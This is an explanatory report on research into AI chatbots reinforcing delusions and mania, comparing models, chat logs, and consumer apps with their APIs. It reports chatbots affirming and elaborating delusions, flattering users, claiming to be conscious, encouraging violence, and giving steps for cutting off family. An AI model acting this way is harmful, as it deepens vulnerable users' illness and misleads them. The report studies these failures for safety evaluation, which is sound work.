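A person with delusions often states the dangerous belief openly, so a model doesn't have to infer it from hints, as it does with an indirect request. The difficulty is answering someone who sincerely believes something false. A model reinforces a delusion when it affirms the belief, elaborates on it or acts on it.

Suppose a user writes that a radio presenter has been sending them small personal messages all week. A model could answer in several ways (these replies are invented):

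| Reply | What it does |
|---|---|
| "That sounds unsettling. It must be hard to relax." | Sympathises with the feeling |
| "When did you first notice this?" | Listens without taking a position |
| "I don't think the presenter is talking to you, but I can see it feels that way. Have you told anyone close to you?" | Doubts the belief and points to other people |
| "You're right, those remarks are too specific to be chance." | Affirms the belief |
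| "The choice of songs may be part of it too." | Elaborates on the belief |
| "Write down each message and I'll help you decode them." | Acts on the belief |

Only the last three replies reinforce the delusion. A model can sympathize with the fear without endorsing the belief, because the fear is real whatever the presenter is doing. Clinicians who treat psychosis similarly aim to take the distress seriously without agreeing with the delusion, and to steer the person towards coping, safety and professional support.

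Neutral listening is harder to keep up. A clinician might ask, "When did you first notice this?" But "What did the presenter tell you today?" assumes there was a message, and a model that asks such questions for ten replies is treating the belief as worth investigating.

A model doesn't reinforce a delusion by agreeing with an odd but harmless belief. For example, a user may feel that their late grandmother's favourite song comes on the radio whenever they need it, and the model may call this a lovely thought. Many people find such ideas comforting and do nothing risky because of them. The same reply could reinforce a delusion if the user had stopped sleeping to wait for the song.

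Even in psychiatry, the boundary between delusions and other beliefs is not sharp. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard diagnostic definition of a delusion as a fixed belief that doesn't change in light of conflicting evidence. Bortolotti (2009), in *Delusion*, a philosophical encyclopedia entry revised in November 2026, notes that the nature of delusions is controversial, though most definitions mention unusual beliefs that appear alongside mental distress. Transluce's judges couldn't establish from a transcript alone how fixed a belief was, so they could score only replies to beliefs that looked delusional.

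Mania is harder to judge because the user may not have said anything false. Someone who has slept three hours and wants to resign tonight to start a company may have a good business idea. A model reinforces the mania if it praises the idea and drafts the resignation letter without considering the lack of sleep. It could instead show interest in the company, ask about sleep and suggest leaving the letter until next week.

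### How far the rates have fallen

In Transluce's tests, the newest models reinforced delusions and mania in about 2% to 36% of simulated conversations, depending on the model. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 did so in 69% to 82%.

| Comparison | Rates | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Best new model and worst old model | 2% and 82% | 41 times lower |
| Worst new model and best old model | 36% and 69% | About half |
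| Best and worst new models | 2% and 36% | 18 times lower |

The best and worst new models both improve on the old ones, but by very different amounts. The worst new model still shows reinforcement in more than a third of such conversations. The new models also vary far more than the three old ones, so a recent release date alone doesn't reliably predict how a model will respond.

The factor of 41 is uncertain. Many of the simulated users were suicidal rather than psychotic or manic, so the 82% rate probably covers only conversations in which the user showed delusions or mania. If a third of the 157 users were psychotic or manic, each variant had about 210 such conversations, and a 2% rate would be about four cases. Chance alone could produce four cases from a true rate anywhere between roughly 0.5% and 5%. The worst old model could therefore reinforce delusions or mania anywhere from 16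 to 160 times as often as the best new one. False alarms by the judge would also distort a 2% rate far more than the higher rates.

Transluce presents the three old models only as examples of older models. It mentions GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 because people have linked them to cases of suicide and psychosis, so they may have been worse than most. Since Transluce gives a single range for delusions and mania, it is unclear whether models have improved equally on both.

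The announcement gives no separate rates for DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, so it doesn't support any claim that Chinese models do worse on delusions.

Differences within one company's products may matter as much as differences between companies. The Washington Times (2026) reports on a study in *JAMA Psychiatry* that gave ChatGPT 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make, along with 79 comparison statements. Every version tested often responded inappropriately to the psychotic statements, and the free version was the most likely to affirm them. The psychiatrists who ran the study were concerned because poorer people are more likely to use the free version and also have a higher risk of psychosis.

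### Evidence from real conversations

Transluce's rates come from invented users. Moore and colleagues collected the real chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages, or about 20,600 per person, compared with about 20 in a Transluce conversation.

Some participants answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. The team developed 28 codes for user and chatbot behavior and used a Gemini model to apply them to every message. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's codes matched the researchers' about as closely as the researchers' codes matched one another.

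Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots were flattering or overly agreeable in more than 80% of theirs and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. In about one in three cases where a user wrote of wanting to hurt others, the chatbot's reply was encouraging.

These figures describe only conversations that had already gone badly, because the team excluded logs with no sign of delusions. The team also had no comparison group of people who talked to a chatbot just as much and stayed well, so the 80% may be typical of how these chatbots wrote to everyone. About nine in ten of the chatbots' messages came from GPT-4o, so the logs are weak evidence about newer models.

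To test newer models, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, reused the logs. They took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of the participants, mostly about 20 messages long. At each point where the original chatbot had replied, they gave another model the same history and had it write the reply instead. An automated judge then scored the new reply for 16 behaviours. The share of replies with behaviours in the delusional category, such as endorsing the user's delusion, varied enormously:

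| Source of the replies | Share with delusional behaviours |
|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |

These are shares of replies rather than conversations, so they aren't directly comparable with Transluce's rates. But the pattern is similar, even though the messages came from real people. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 did badly, and GPT-5.4 did much better. This makes it less likely that Transluce's result depends on a quirk of its simulated users.

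GPT-4o did worse than its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo. Transluce tested no model released before May 2024, the month GPT-4o came out, so its comparison starts after OpenAI's models had apparently become worse. Part of the later improvement is therefore a recovery, but GPT-5.4 also improved on GPT-4 Turbo, with half its rate.

Progress was also uneven across developers and behaviours. Although Grok 4.20 is a 2026 model from an American company, it reinforced delusions more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The small Chinese model Qwen3.5-9B reinforced them in only about 13% of replies, while a much larger Qwen model did considerably worse. But Qwen3.5-9B also rarely discouraged harm, doing so in just 5% of the replies where it had reason to, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

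The original chatbots had a rate of 86.2%. GPT-4o wrote most of those replies, but when the researchers ran it again on the same histories, its rate was only 50.3%. One reason is that they had selected stretches where the original reply was harmful, and a second attempt will often turn out better. The original chatbots may also have had instructions and memories of earlier chats that the test left out. It is therefore fairer to compare a new model with the rerun GPT-4o than with the original logs.

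### Why models go along with a delusion

One likely cause is training that rewards agreement. Developers commonly refine a model by having people or another model compare pairs of replies, then training it to write more like the winning replies. If agreeable replies win slightly more often, the model learns to agree.

A simplified calculation shows how a mild preference can produce a strong habit. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing reply to the critical one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In the standard mathematical description of this training, the odds that the finished model agrees are:

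new odds = old odds × 1.5^(1/β)

Here β sets how strongly training penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that originally agreed half the time would agree about 98% of the time. These numbers are illustrative. Developers can counteract the effect by rewarding honest disagreement.

GPT-4o's history fits this explanation imperfectly. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, note that few people reported delusions involving GPT-4o until about a year after its release, when OpenAI's updates had made it more sycophantic. They call the timing suggestive but allow that more attention to the problem may have produced more reports. However, when they tested the original 2024 version, it already accepted delusional claims readily. On a scale from 0 to 3, it averaged 2.13 for accepting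 the user's premise but only 1.00 for praise.

Flattering a user and adopting the user's view of the world are therefore separate behaviors, and a developer could train away the flattery without changing the other. Warmth is separate too. GPT-4o was the least warm of the five models that Nicholls and colleagues tested, so making a model colder wouldn't necessarily make it safer.

Another possible cause is that models mistake a delusion for fiction. The Qwen models in DelusionEval produce readable reasoning before they answer, and the larger one often justified its replies there by classifying the conversation as creative writing, metaphor or role-play. With one user who was discussing whether AI is sentient, it reasoned that it shouldn't claim sentience in a scientific sense but was alive within the story, though the user may not have thought it was a story. More reasoning didn't reliably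 help. At a high reasoning setting, GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviours fell by 2.6 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

A model may also build on its own earlier affirmations. It writes each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own replies. If its last five replies treated the radio messages as real, the most natural continuation is a sixth that does the same. Nicholls and colleagues compare this to many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a conversation with examples of forbidden behaviour until the model copies them. A conversation with a deluded user may have the same effect, even though the user isn't attacking the model.

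Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, tried to separate some of these explanations. The experiments, posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, used simulated users with Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a Qwen model. After a model affirmed claims in conversation, Luthra presented those claims to it on their own, and it criticised them correctly, so it had the knowledge to reject them but did not use it in the conversation.

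Luthra then tried to correct the models partway through the conversations. In separate corrections, Luthra told the model to be honest, told it that its replies had made the user more confident, and asked it to assess its own conduct. The models explicitly pushed back after each correction. But once the simulated user returned to the original line of thought, the models drifted back to affirming it within a few turns.

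Luthra also tested whether models defer to apparent experts or get distracted by emotional content. Neither telling the model that the user was senior nor removing the emotional and existential material made a clear difference. Both results come from small samples on a single model, and Luthra also tested most of the other corrections only on Haiku 5.5. Luthra's preferred explanation is that a brief correction can't outweigh the affirmations already in the conversation, but the experiments didn't test this. A direct test would keep the user's messages the same and replace the model's earlier affirmations with sceptical replies.

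SIM-VAIL came close to this by replacing a single bad reply. Later replies became less concerning, which supports the idea of drift, though the effect was small. DelusionEval suggests that something else is also involved. Adding 100 earlier messages raised GPT-5.4's delusional behaviours by about four percentage points, even after the researchers accounted for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. The user's own messages may contribute, or a long history may weaken the influence of the model's safety training.

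Repetition can also shift models on plain facts. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test in which seven models repeatedly received the same false statement, such as that a square has five sides. They affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of responses, depending on the model, and some switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it.

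The highest of these rates is modest for a single reply, but at that rate a model would give way at least once in ten independent replies about 73% of the time. A delusion is also harder to reject than a five-sided square, because the user describes personal experiences that the model can't check.

### When a long conversation makes a model more careful

Models don't always drift in long conversations. Nicholls and colleagues, mainly at the City University of New York and King's College London, gave five models the same long history of a worsening delusion, and two became more protective as the history grew.

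A researcher created the history by playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. Lee talked to GPT-5 Instant in the ordinary ChatGPT app for 116 turns in September 2025. By the end, Lee believed that he could edit reality, and the chatbot had taken the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and was helping him log evidence for the simulation.

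The team then inserted this history into each of the five models, which would process Anima's replies as their own. Each model answered 12 test messages three times, with no history, with the first 50 turns and with all 116. In some, Lee proposed stopping his psychiatric medication or cutting off his family. Each model also answered four messages that made sense only after the full history, bringing the total to 200 replies.

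Trained human raters scored nearly all the replies from 0 to 3 on several behaviours, without knowing which model had written each one. The risk score averages the ratings for four of these behaviours: accepting the delusion, adding to it, advising the user to act on it, and making misleading claims about AI, such as that the model is conscious. The safety score averages the ratings for challenging the delusion, showing concern, pointing to outside help and calming the situation.

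| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

Release dates don't explain the large gap between the two groups. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast came out within a month of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant, but their scores did not differ significantly from those of GPT-4o, which was 18 months older. By the end of 2025, some developers had evidently found ways to prevent reinforcement that others had not yet applied.

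GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. It denied having emotions or consciousness when it had no history, but claimed to be an emergent mind when given all 116 turns. When Lee proposed stopping his medication, the model advised him to consult the prescriber, but it also accepted his delusion that the drug was dulling his perception of the simulation and suggested that he record what came through without it.

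Grok 4.1 Fast had an average risk score of 1.65 even without any conversation history. It often responded to a delusional message as though the user had invited it to write fantasy or science fiction together. When Lee wanted to cut off his family for the sake of his mission, it gave him practical steps, again with no earlier conversation.

The safety scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant rose significantly as the history grew. Both models responded as if the long record of escalating beliefs were evidence that the user was unwell, rather than a set of premises to continue from. They often used the existing relationship to help Lee accept the change, and took responsibility for earlier mistakes so that he wouldn't feel betrayed. GPT-5 Instant had made those mistakes, so GPT-5.2 was rejecting a delusion that its predecessor had helped to build three months before.

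The result is encouraging but narrow, since it concerns one user with one main delusion and the statistical comparisons rest on 12 test messages. The team generated only one reply for each combination, though the model's stance stayed largely the same when they repeated two combinations. A single rater scored 135 of the replies, and the raters could see how much history preceded each reply, which might have influenced their scores.

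By contrast, DelusionEval found that GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, showed more delusional behaviours and discouraged violence less often as its conversation history grew longer. DelusionEval also reports that the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 earlier messages added.

The difference may come from the test messages. Nicholls and colleagues wrote theirs to target specific dangers, and a plan to stop medication is an obvious warning sign. Most messages in a real delusional conversation are less dramatic, so a model may become more careful at the dangerous moments and still drift between them. Nobody has tested this by running both sets of messages on the same models.

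Transluce's 20-message conversations can't show how models behave over weeks of use. If some models become safer as conversations get longer and others more dangerous, as the study with Lee suggests, short conversations make models look more alike than longer ones would. SIM-VAIL found that concerning behaviour built up even within ten exchanges, most steeply with manic and psychotic users. A low rate of reinforcement in a short test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for safety in long-term use.

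### Whether chatbots cause psychosis

Even when a transcript shows that a chatbot affirmed a delusion, it can't show that the person would have stayed well otherwise. The same affirming replies could appear whether the chatbot started the delusion, made an existing one worse, or was merely in use while it developed.

Illness can also lead to chatbot use. Someone in the early stages of psychosis or mania may sleep badly, withdraw from friends and spend the night writing to a chatbot. Lack of sleep and isolation are linked to these episodes, so heavy use and illness could occur together even if the chatbot had no effect. Nicholls and colleagues note that documented cases include people with existing psychotic or mood disorders, people who used stimulants, and people with no psychiatric history. A case with no history is more suggestive of a chatbot effect, but every patient with psychosis has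 a first episode, and first episodes occurred long before chatbots existed.

OpenAI has reported more than 900 million ChatGPT users, so some will develop psychosis whether or not the chatbot contributes. If 25 in every 100,000 people developed psychosis in a year (an illustrative figure), about 225,000 of those users would do so even if ChatGPT were harmless, and many of them would have delusional chats on record. If ChatGPT raised the risk by a tenth, it would cause 22,500 more cases, a serious harm that would still be hard to detect among the others. Counting cases can't show whether ChatGPT raises the risk, so researchers would have to compare the rate of psychosis among similar people who use chatbots differently.

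The 19 logs can't provide that comparison, because every participant had already reported harm. Moore and colleagues found that declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations, but they acknowledge that such messages might prolong conversations or result from long ones. They also cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. The psychiatrists' judgments are valuable because they know their patients' histories, but their notes don't establish what would have happened without the chatbot.

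Experiments can show that chatbots change what people believe. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory, and it substantially moved belief in both directions. People whose model argued for the theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and trusted AI more afterward, than people whose model argued against the theory.

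This is direct evidence that a model can persuade ordinary people of false things, and that people can find a model helpful while it misleads them. It is much weaker evidence about psychosis. The models were instructed to persuade, and a later correction reversed the effect, whereas a delusion, by the usual definition, persists despite correction. Experiments of this kind also can't go much further, because it would be unethical for researchers to try to induce a delusion.

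A chatbot can do harm even if it didn't cause the illness. When Lee asked whether he might be unwell, GPT-4o reassured him that the glitches were real and that his understanding of the simulation was coherent. A real person who asks that question still has some doubt about the delusion, which a friend or doctor could use to get them into treatment sooner.

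## The chatbot app compared with the API

Transluce compared old and new models through the API, but most people who write to a chatbot in a crisis use an app. The API tests overstate the danger to ordinary users if apps add strong protections, and understate it if apps add anything that makes a model more agreeable.

### What an app adds

When someone sends a message in a chatbot app, a classifier (a separate model that detects one kind of content) may check it for signs of crisis. The app combines the message with hidden instructions from the developer (the system prompt) and sometimes with notes from the user's earlier chats (memory). A router may then choose which of several models will answer. After the model writes its reply, a filter may block it, or the app may show a notice with crisis-line details (a resource banner) beside it.

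Apps use these parts differently. Meta AI's classifier blocks harmful requests before the model can respond, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026). ChatGPT's router moves sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer.

Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, told the technology newsletter Platformer that context from past conversations could improve ChatGPT's responses. For example, a model that remembers a user's suicidal thoughts from last week is better placed to recognise that today's short story is about the user. But Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, suspect that memory also contributes to reinforcing delusions. It could carry a false belief from an earlier chat into a new one.

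### Why most tests use the API

The API is cheap and easy to automate. For *AI Induced Psychosis*, one researcher spent about $100 testing eleven models on simulated users with worsening psychosis. Weilnhammer and colleagues accessed all nine of their chatbots through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers API access to many companies' models. The API also lets researchers control a model's settings and leave out the system prompt.

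Testing a chatbot app is slower than testing a model through the API. Kirgis and colleagues, most of them at Princeton, ran 14 scenarios about delusions and conspiracy theories on GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in ChatGPT and through the API. This produced 56 conversations of 20 turns each. For the 28 in ChatGPT, research assistants pasted all 560 messages into the app by hand. Running Transluce's 50,000 conversations this way would have required pasting about half a million messages.

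OpenAI's documentation presented the API versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 as matching the ones in ChatGPT, but they behaved differently. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, and referred users to outside help about one-fortieth as often. GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the app. Testing only through the API would therefore have made GPT-4o look worse than it was for ChatGPT's users, and GPT-5 slightly better.

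These results come from only 14 conversations per model and route. The two human raters agreed only moderately on individual behaviours (a correlation of 0.41), though the main results held whichever rater's scores the team used.

The date of a test can matter as much as whether it uses the app or the API. An earlier test ran the same 14 scenarios on GPT-5 through the API in August 2025 and found about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October, under the same model name, there was far more helpful behaviour than harmful behaviour. A researcher who tested the API in one month and the app in another could easily mistake an update for an effect of the app.

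### What Transluce found in the apps

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce privileged access to study how their apps differ from their APIs. Transluce found that, apart from resource banners, models are not generally safer in the app than through the API.

"Not generally" means an app could still make one model safer and another less safe, or reduce one behaviour while increasing another. But the finding contradicts the common assumption that a company's own app reliably adds protection to a riskier model. It also makes API results a more reasonable guide to how current models behave in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Only the companies behind these three apps provided access, so the finding may not hold for Grok or Meta AI.

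The result is plausible because recent models almost never endorse suicide even through the API, so an app has few endorsements left to prevent. A filter would also have trouble detecting the indirect requests that models still carry out, such as one for a farewell note, because the note may contain no alarming words.

### Thirty questions through both routes

Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) seem to show the opposite in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. They used the 30 questions from the earlier RAND study, whose lead researcher, Ryan McBain, is also on this team. They asked five chatbots each question 100 times through the app and 100 times through the API, for a total of 30,000 responses. They submitted the paper in April 2026, and the final version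 appeared in October.

The team tested the apps and the API on the same three days in March, using a program that controlled a web browser for the apps. An automated judge then classified each response as direct if it answered the question with specific information or guidance. The judge's classifications matched those of human coders on 96.3% of a sample of 300.

Overall, 77.4% of API responses were direct, compared with 62.2% in the apps. The difference was larger for the 11 questions that clinicians had rated as high or very high risk. The rates for each chatbot, calculated from the published counts, show how unevenly the apps helped:

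| Chatbot | Very high risk, API | Very high risk, app | High risk, API | High risk, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 0.2% | 5.8% | 61.4% | 40.6% |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.6) | 48.2% | 0% | 95.4% | 60.6% |
| Gemini (3 Flash Preview) | 15.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% | 85.2% |
| Grok (4.1 Fast) | 43.0% | 2.7% | 98.8% | 17.6% |
| Llama (4 Scout) | 16.7% | 0.2% | 80.0% | 37.8% |
| All five | 24.8% | 4.6% | 80.1% | 48.4% |

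These rates are based on only six very-high-risk questions, so a single question can change them a lot. Through the API, Claude answered three of the six at least 90% of the time and never answered the other three. In the app, it answered none of the six.

The overall figures are a poor measure of safety because a direct answer is sometimes appropriate. In one prompt, a user reported suicidal thoughts and asked for advice. Grok answered it directly all 100 times through the API but never in the app. This lowers Grok's overall rate of direct answers in the app and makes the app look safer, although Cantor and colleagues say that a direct answer with crisis resources is appropriate for such prompts.

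Many of the direct answers to the riskier questions were also mixed responses. In the apps, 73.9% of these direct answers included a referral to a crisis line or a professional, compared with 64.4% through the API.

### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the difference between the apps and the API comes from Grok and Llama. Together, these two gave direct answers to high-risk questions 89.4% of the time through the API and 27.7% in the apps. For ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini together, the rate fell only from 73.9% to 62.1%. Results varied among these three, whose makers gave Transluce access. In the apps, Claude was much safer, Gemini answered more high-risk questions, and ChatGPT did better on high-risk questions but slightly worse on the most dangerous ones. "Not generally safer" is a fair description of these results, so the studies disagree less than their headlines suggest.

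The kind of test probably explains much of the rest. Cantor and colleagues sent each question as the only message in a conversation. Many of the riskier questions asked openly for dangerous information, so the danger was obvious enough for a filter or a line in the system prompt to catch. In Transluce's longer conversations, the danger may be apparent only when an ordinary-looking request is read together with a despairing remark made much earlier.

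The Canadian *Online Harms AI Audit* suggests that how well an app's safeguards work depends more on how openly the user seeks harmful content than on how long the conversation is. Its testers made 420 attempts, each over several turns, to draw harmful content out of AI products on topics that included self-harm. ChatGPT's app again tested safer than its API. Only 5% of the attacks on Meta AI succeeded, which the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy attributes to Meta AI's classifier. App safeguards seem to work best against requests for forbidden material, even over several turns, but most of the remaining failures in Transluce's study did not involve such requests.

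Neither Cantor's team nor Kirgis's tested the effect of memory. Cantor and colleagues turned it off where they could, and Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats. This was reasonable because memory would have let one test affect the next, but many real users have it on.

Outsiders could partly determine which safeguard causes the difference between the app and the API. Anthropic publishes the Claude app's system prompt and says it adds none to API requests by default. A researcher could include the published prompt in API requests and measure how much of Claude's 48-point gap disappears. The same experiment isn't possible with ChatGPT or Meta AI because OpenAI and Meta haven't disclosed their prompts.

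Cantor and colleagues suggest that companies offer a stable way to test the consumer product automatically. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, has published recommendations by researchers who want to make something similar compulsory. Kirgis and colleagues' experience shows that such access would have to include the router, filters and system prompt, since OpenAI already offered API models that were supposed to match ChatGPT.

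Tests of the bare API would still be useful because other companies build products on it, and if a developer adds no safeguards, users get the model's own behaviour. Cantor and colleagues give the example of a child who tells a video game character about suicidal thoughts.

### The older models

Transluce could test GPT-4o and its generation only through the API, so its study doesn't show what ChatGPT's users experienced in 2024 or 2025.

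Kirgis and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence, because they tested GPT-4o while it was still in ChatGPT. In the app, it showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. Through the API, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much of this behaviour as in the app and GPT-5 slightly less, so the gap was roughly six times or more. GPT-5 was therefore better than GPT-4o in the app too, but by a smaller margin than through the API.

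If Transluce's figures are exaggerated to the same degree, the older models would have reinforced delusions and mania in about 35% to 41% of conversations in their apps, half the 69% to 82% measured through the API. That is about as high as the rate for the worst of the newest models (36%) and far above the rate for the best (2%). This estimate is rough, because Kirgis and colleagues measured how much harmful behaviour each turn contained, while Transluce measured the share of conversations that contained any. The true rates could also have been higher in the apps, where memory was available and users had much longer conversations.

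Transluce tested both old and new models through the API, so its conclusion that the models themselves improved still holds. Its findings about what current models do well and badly also hold. The size of the improvement for app users is much less certain, particularly for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, which Kirgis and colleagues didn't test. Nobody can now run the missing tests in the original apps.

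### What a resource banner can do

A banner has some advantages over a referral written by the model. The developer can correct an outdated phone number for every user at once, and the conversation can continue below the banner. A banner triggered by a separate classifier can also appear when the model fails to detect the danger.

But a banner doesn't remove harmful material from the reply, and it may not appear at all. In one published test, a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 written cases involving suicidal thoughts, according to *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a page on a mental health app's website. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 58%. A notice about suicide is also of little use to someone who is manic and feels better than ever.

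There is very little evidence on whether people follow these notices. Transluce's study can't measure this because its users are simulated. Platformer points out that such messages are easy to ignore, and Sophie Rottenberg confided in ChatGPT for months although it had told her to call 988. But the notices could be worthwhile even if few people respond. If all of the roughly 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's estimate saw a banner and a hypothetical 1% called, that would be 12,000 calls a week. A company could find out more by showing users different versions of the banner at random and counting how many tap the number, though a tap doesn't guarantee a conversation.

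Anthropic told Axios that it has invested in expert-informed training and in classifiers that "recognize signs of crisis and surface support in real time". The statement doesn't include figures for how many crises the classifiers catch or how often they raise false alarms. It is compatible with Transluce's finding, because a classifier that only displays support would improve the app without changing what Claude writes. Something in the Claude app did change Claude's replies to the most dangerous of the 30 questions, but Cantor and colleagues' results can't show whether it was a classifier or the system prompt.

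Other safeguards try to connect the user with a person. Heidecke told Platformer that OpenAI was exploring a button for messaging an emergency contact or calling a hotline, so that users wouldn't have to switch to the phone app. ChatGPT's trusted contact feature can itself alert a friend, but the user has to set it up beforehand. In September, NPR had trouble finding the feature and warned that setting it up could be challenging for someone in crisis (Chatterjee, 2026, *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*). Alerts to parents don't require a child to ask for help, but when a campaign group tested ChatGPT with simulated children in crisis, ChatGPT failed to send the promised alert in almost all cases, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026).

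## How independent the study was

Transluce tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and relied on those companies' help to compare the apps with the API. Employees of two of the companies are among its donors. How far this undermines the study's independence depends on four questions, which have quite different answers: who paid for the work, who controlled access to the models, who could edit or delay the results, and who can check the data.

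### Who pays

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that Anthropic employees donated 32% of its 2025 revenue out of their own holdings, and OpenAI employees donated 6%. The donors put no limits on how Transluce could use any of this money. Transluce received nothing directly from AI developers as organizations. Its rules allow it to charge developers for evaluations if it discloses this, but it had not done any paid evaluations as of 3 November 2026.

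Together, the two groups of employees supplied 38% of Transluce's revenue. The share from AI wealth more broadly could be higher, because Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. Someone who left Anthropic a month before donating wouldn't count, even if they still owned Anthropic shares. The figures are for the year before the study came out.

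A company can't cancel an employee's donation as it could its own payment, and some donors may give because they want outsiders to find their employer's mistakes. But an employee who owns shares has a financial interest in how the company's models look, and Transluce has a reason to stay on good terms with people who supply almost a third of its income. The conflict also affects Transluce's tests of ChatGPT, because a bad result for OpenAI could help Anthropic.

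Transluce has some protections for its independence. It refuses funding that would give the funder editorial control, and it owns no equity in AI developers. It also bars anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, from evaluating that developer's models.

The results show no obvious favouritism. Transluce named Claude Opus 4 alongside GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 as models that often reinforced delusions. This is only mildly reassuring, because the companies had already replaced those models and all three benefit from the finding that newer ones are safer. It is more reassuring that two other studies support the main conclusion. Moore and colleagues, using real chat logs, and Kirgis and colleagues, testing ChatGPT itself, also found GPT-4o considerably worse than its successors.

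### The AEF-1 standard

Transluce published the study with a disclosure of its working conditions that follows AEF-1, a standard and checklist for third-party AI evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organizations, issued it on 4 December 2025. Under AEF-1, a developer must not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest and publish its policies for handling conflicts and reporting the vulnerabilities it finds.

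Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), cites the mental health study as an early example of a study adopting the forum's AEF-1 standard. The disclosure is useful because it gives outsiders specific statements to check. But Transluce was reporting on itself under a standard from a body it leads, so the disclosure is not an outside endorsement.

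Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard leaves large gaps. Its checklist covers jobs that evaluation staff simultaneously hold at the developer or a direct competitor, but not a job that ended last month, past consulting or a pending job offer. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

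One of Bak-Coleman's examples comes from the mental health study. Luke Hewitt, a co-author, had previously consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI lists Hewitt as a contributor to the system card (the safety report) for GPT-4o, one of the models in the study. Answering the checklist question wouldn't reveal these ties, though following the general duty to disclose potential conflicts might. The ties are weak evidence of bias, given how badly GPT-4o did, but readers need to know about them to judge for themselves.

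Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. In cardiology, an expert with ties to a company whose drug competes with the one being discussed can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. Transluce's own policy is stricter than AEF-1's rule on control in one respect, because Transluce promises to disclose, alongside the results, funding from a developer's immediate competitors and their employees.

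### Who controls access

Transluce needed little help from the AI companies to compare old and new models, because anyone can pay to use the APIs. But the companies' cooperation mattered for the realism of the simulated users and for the comparison between apps and APIs.

| Developer | Supplied usage patterns | Gave privileged access for the app comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
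| Google DeepMind | No | Yes |
| Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | No | No |

Developers that didn't cooperate had less influence on the study, but Transluce also had less chance to credit their apps' safeguards. This could matter a lot for Meta and SpaceXAI, because in Cantor and colleagues' test, the Llama and Grok apps gave far fewer direct answers to high-risk questions than the API did. Using Transluce's API results to compare Grok with ChatGPT as consumer products could therefore be unfair to Grok.

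OpenAI and Anthropic scanned the chats for usage patterns themselves, so Transluce had to trust them to do it properly. If a scan missed the most disturbing conversations, the simulated users might be too mild, and no one outside the company, including Transluce, could easily tell.

### Who can edit or delay the results

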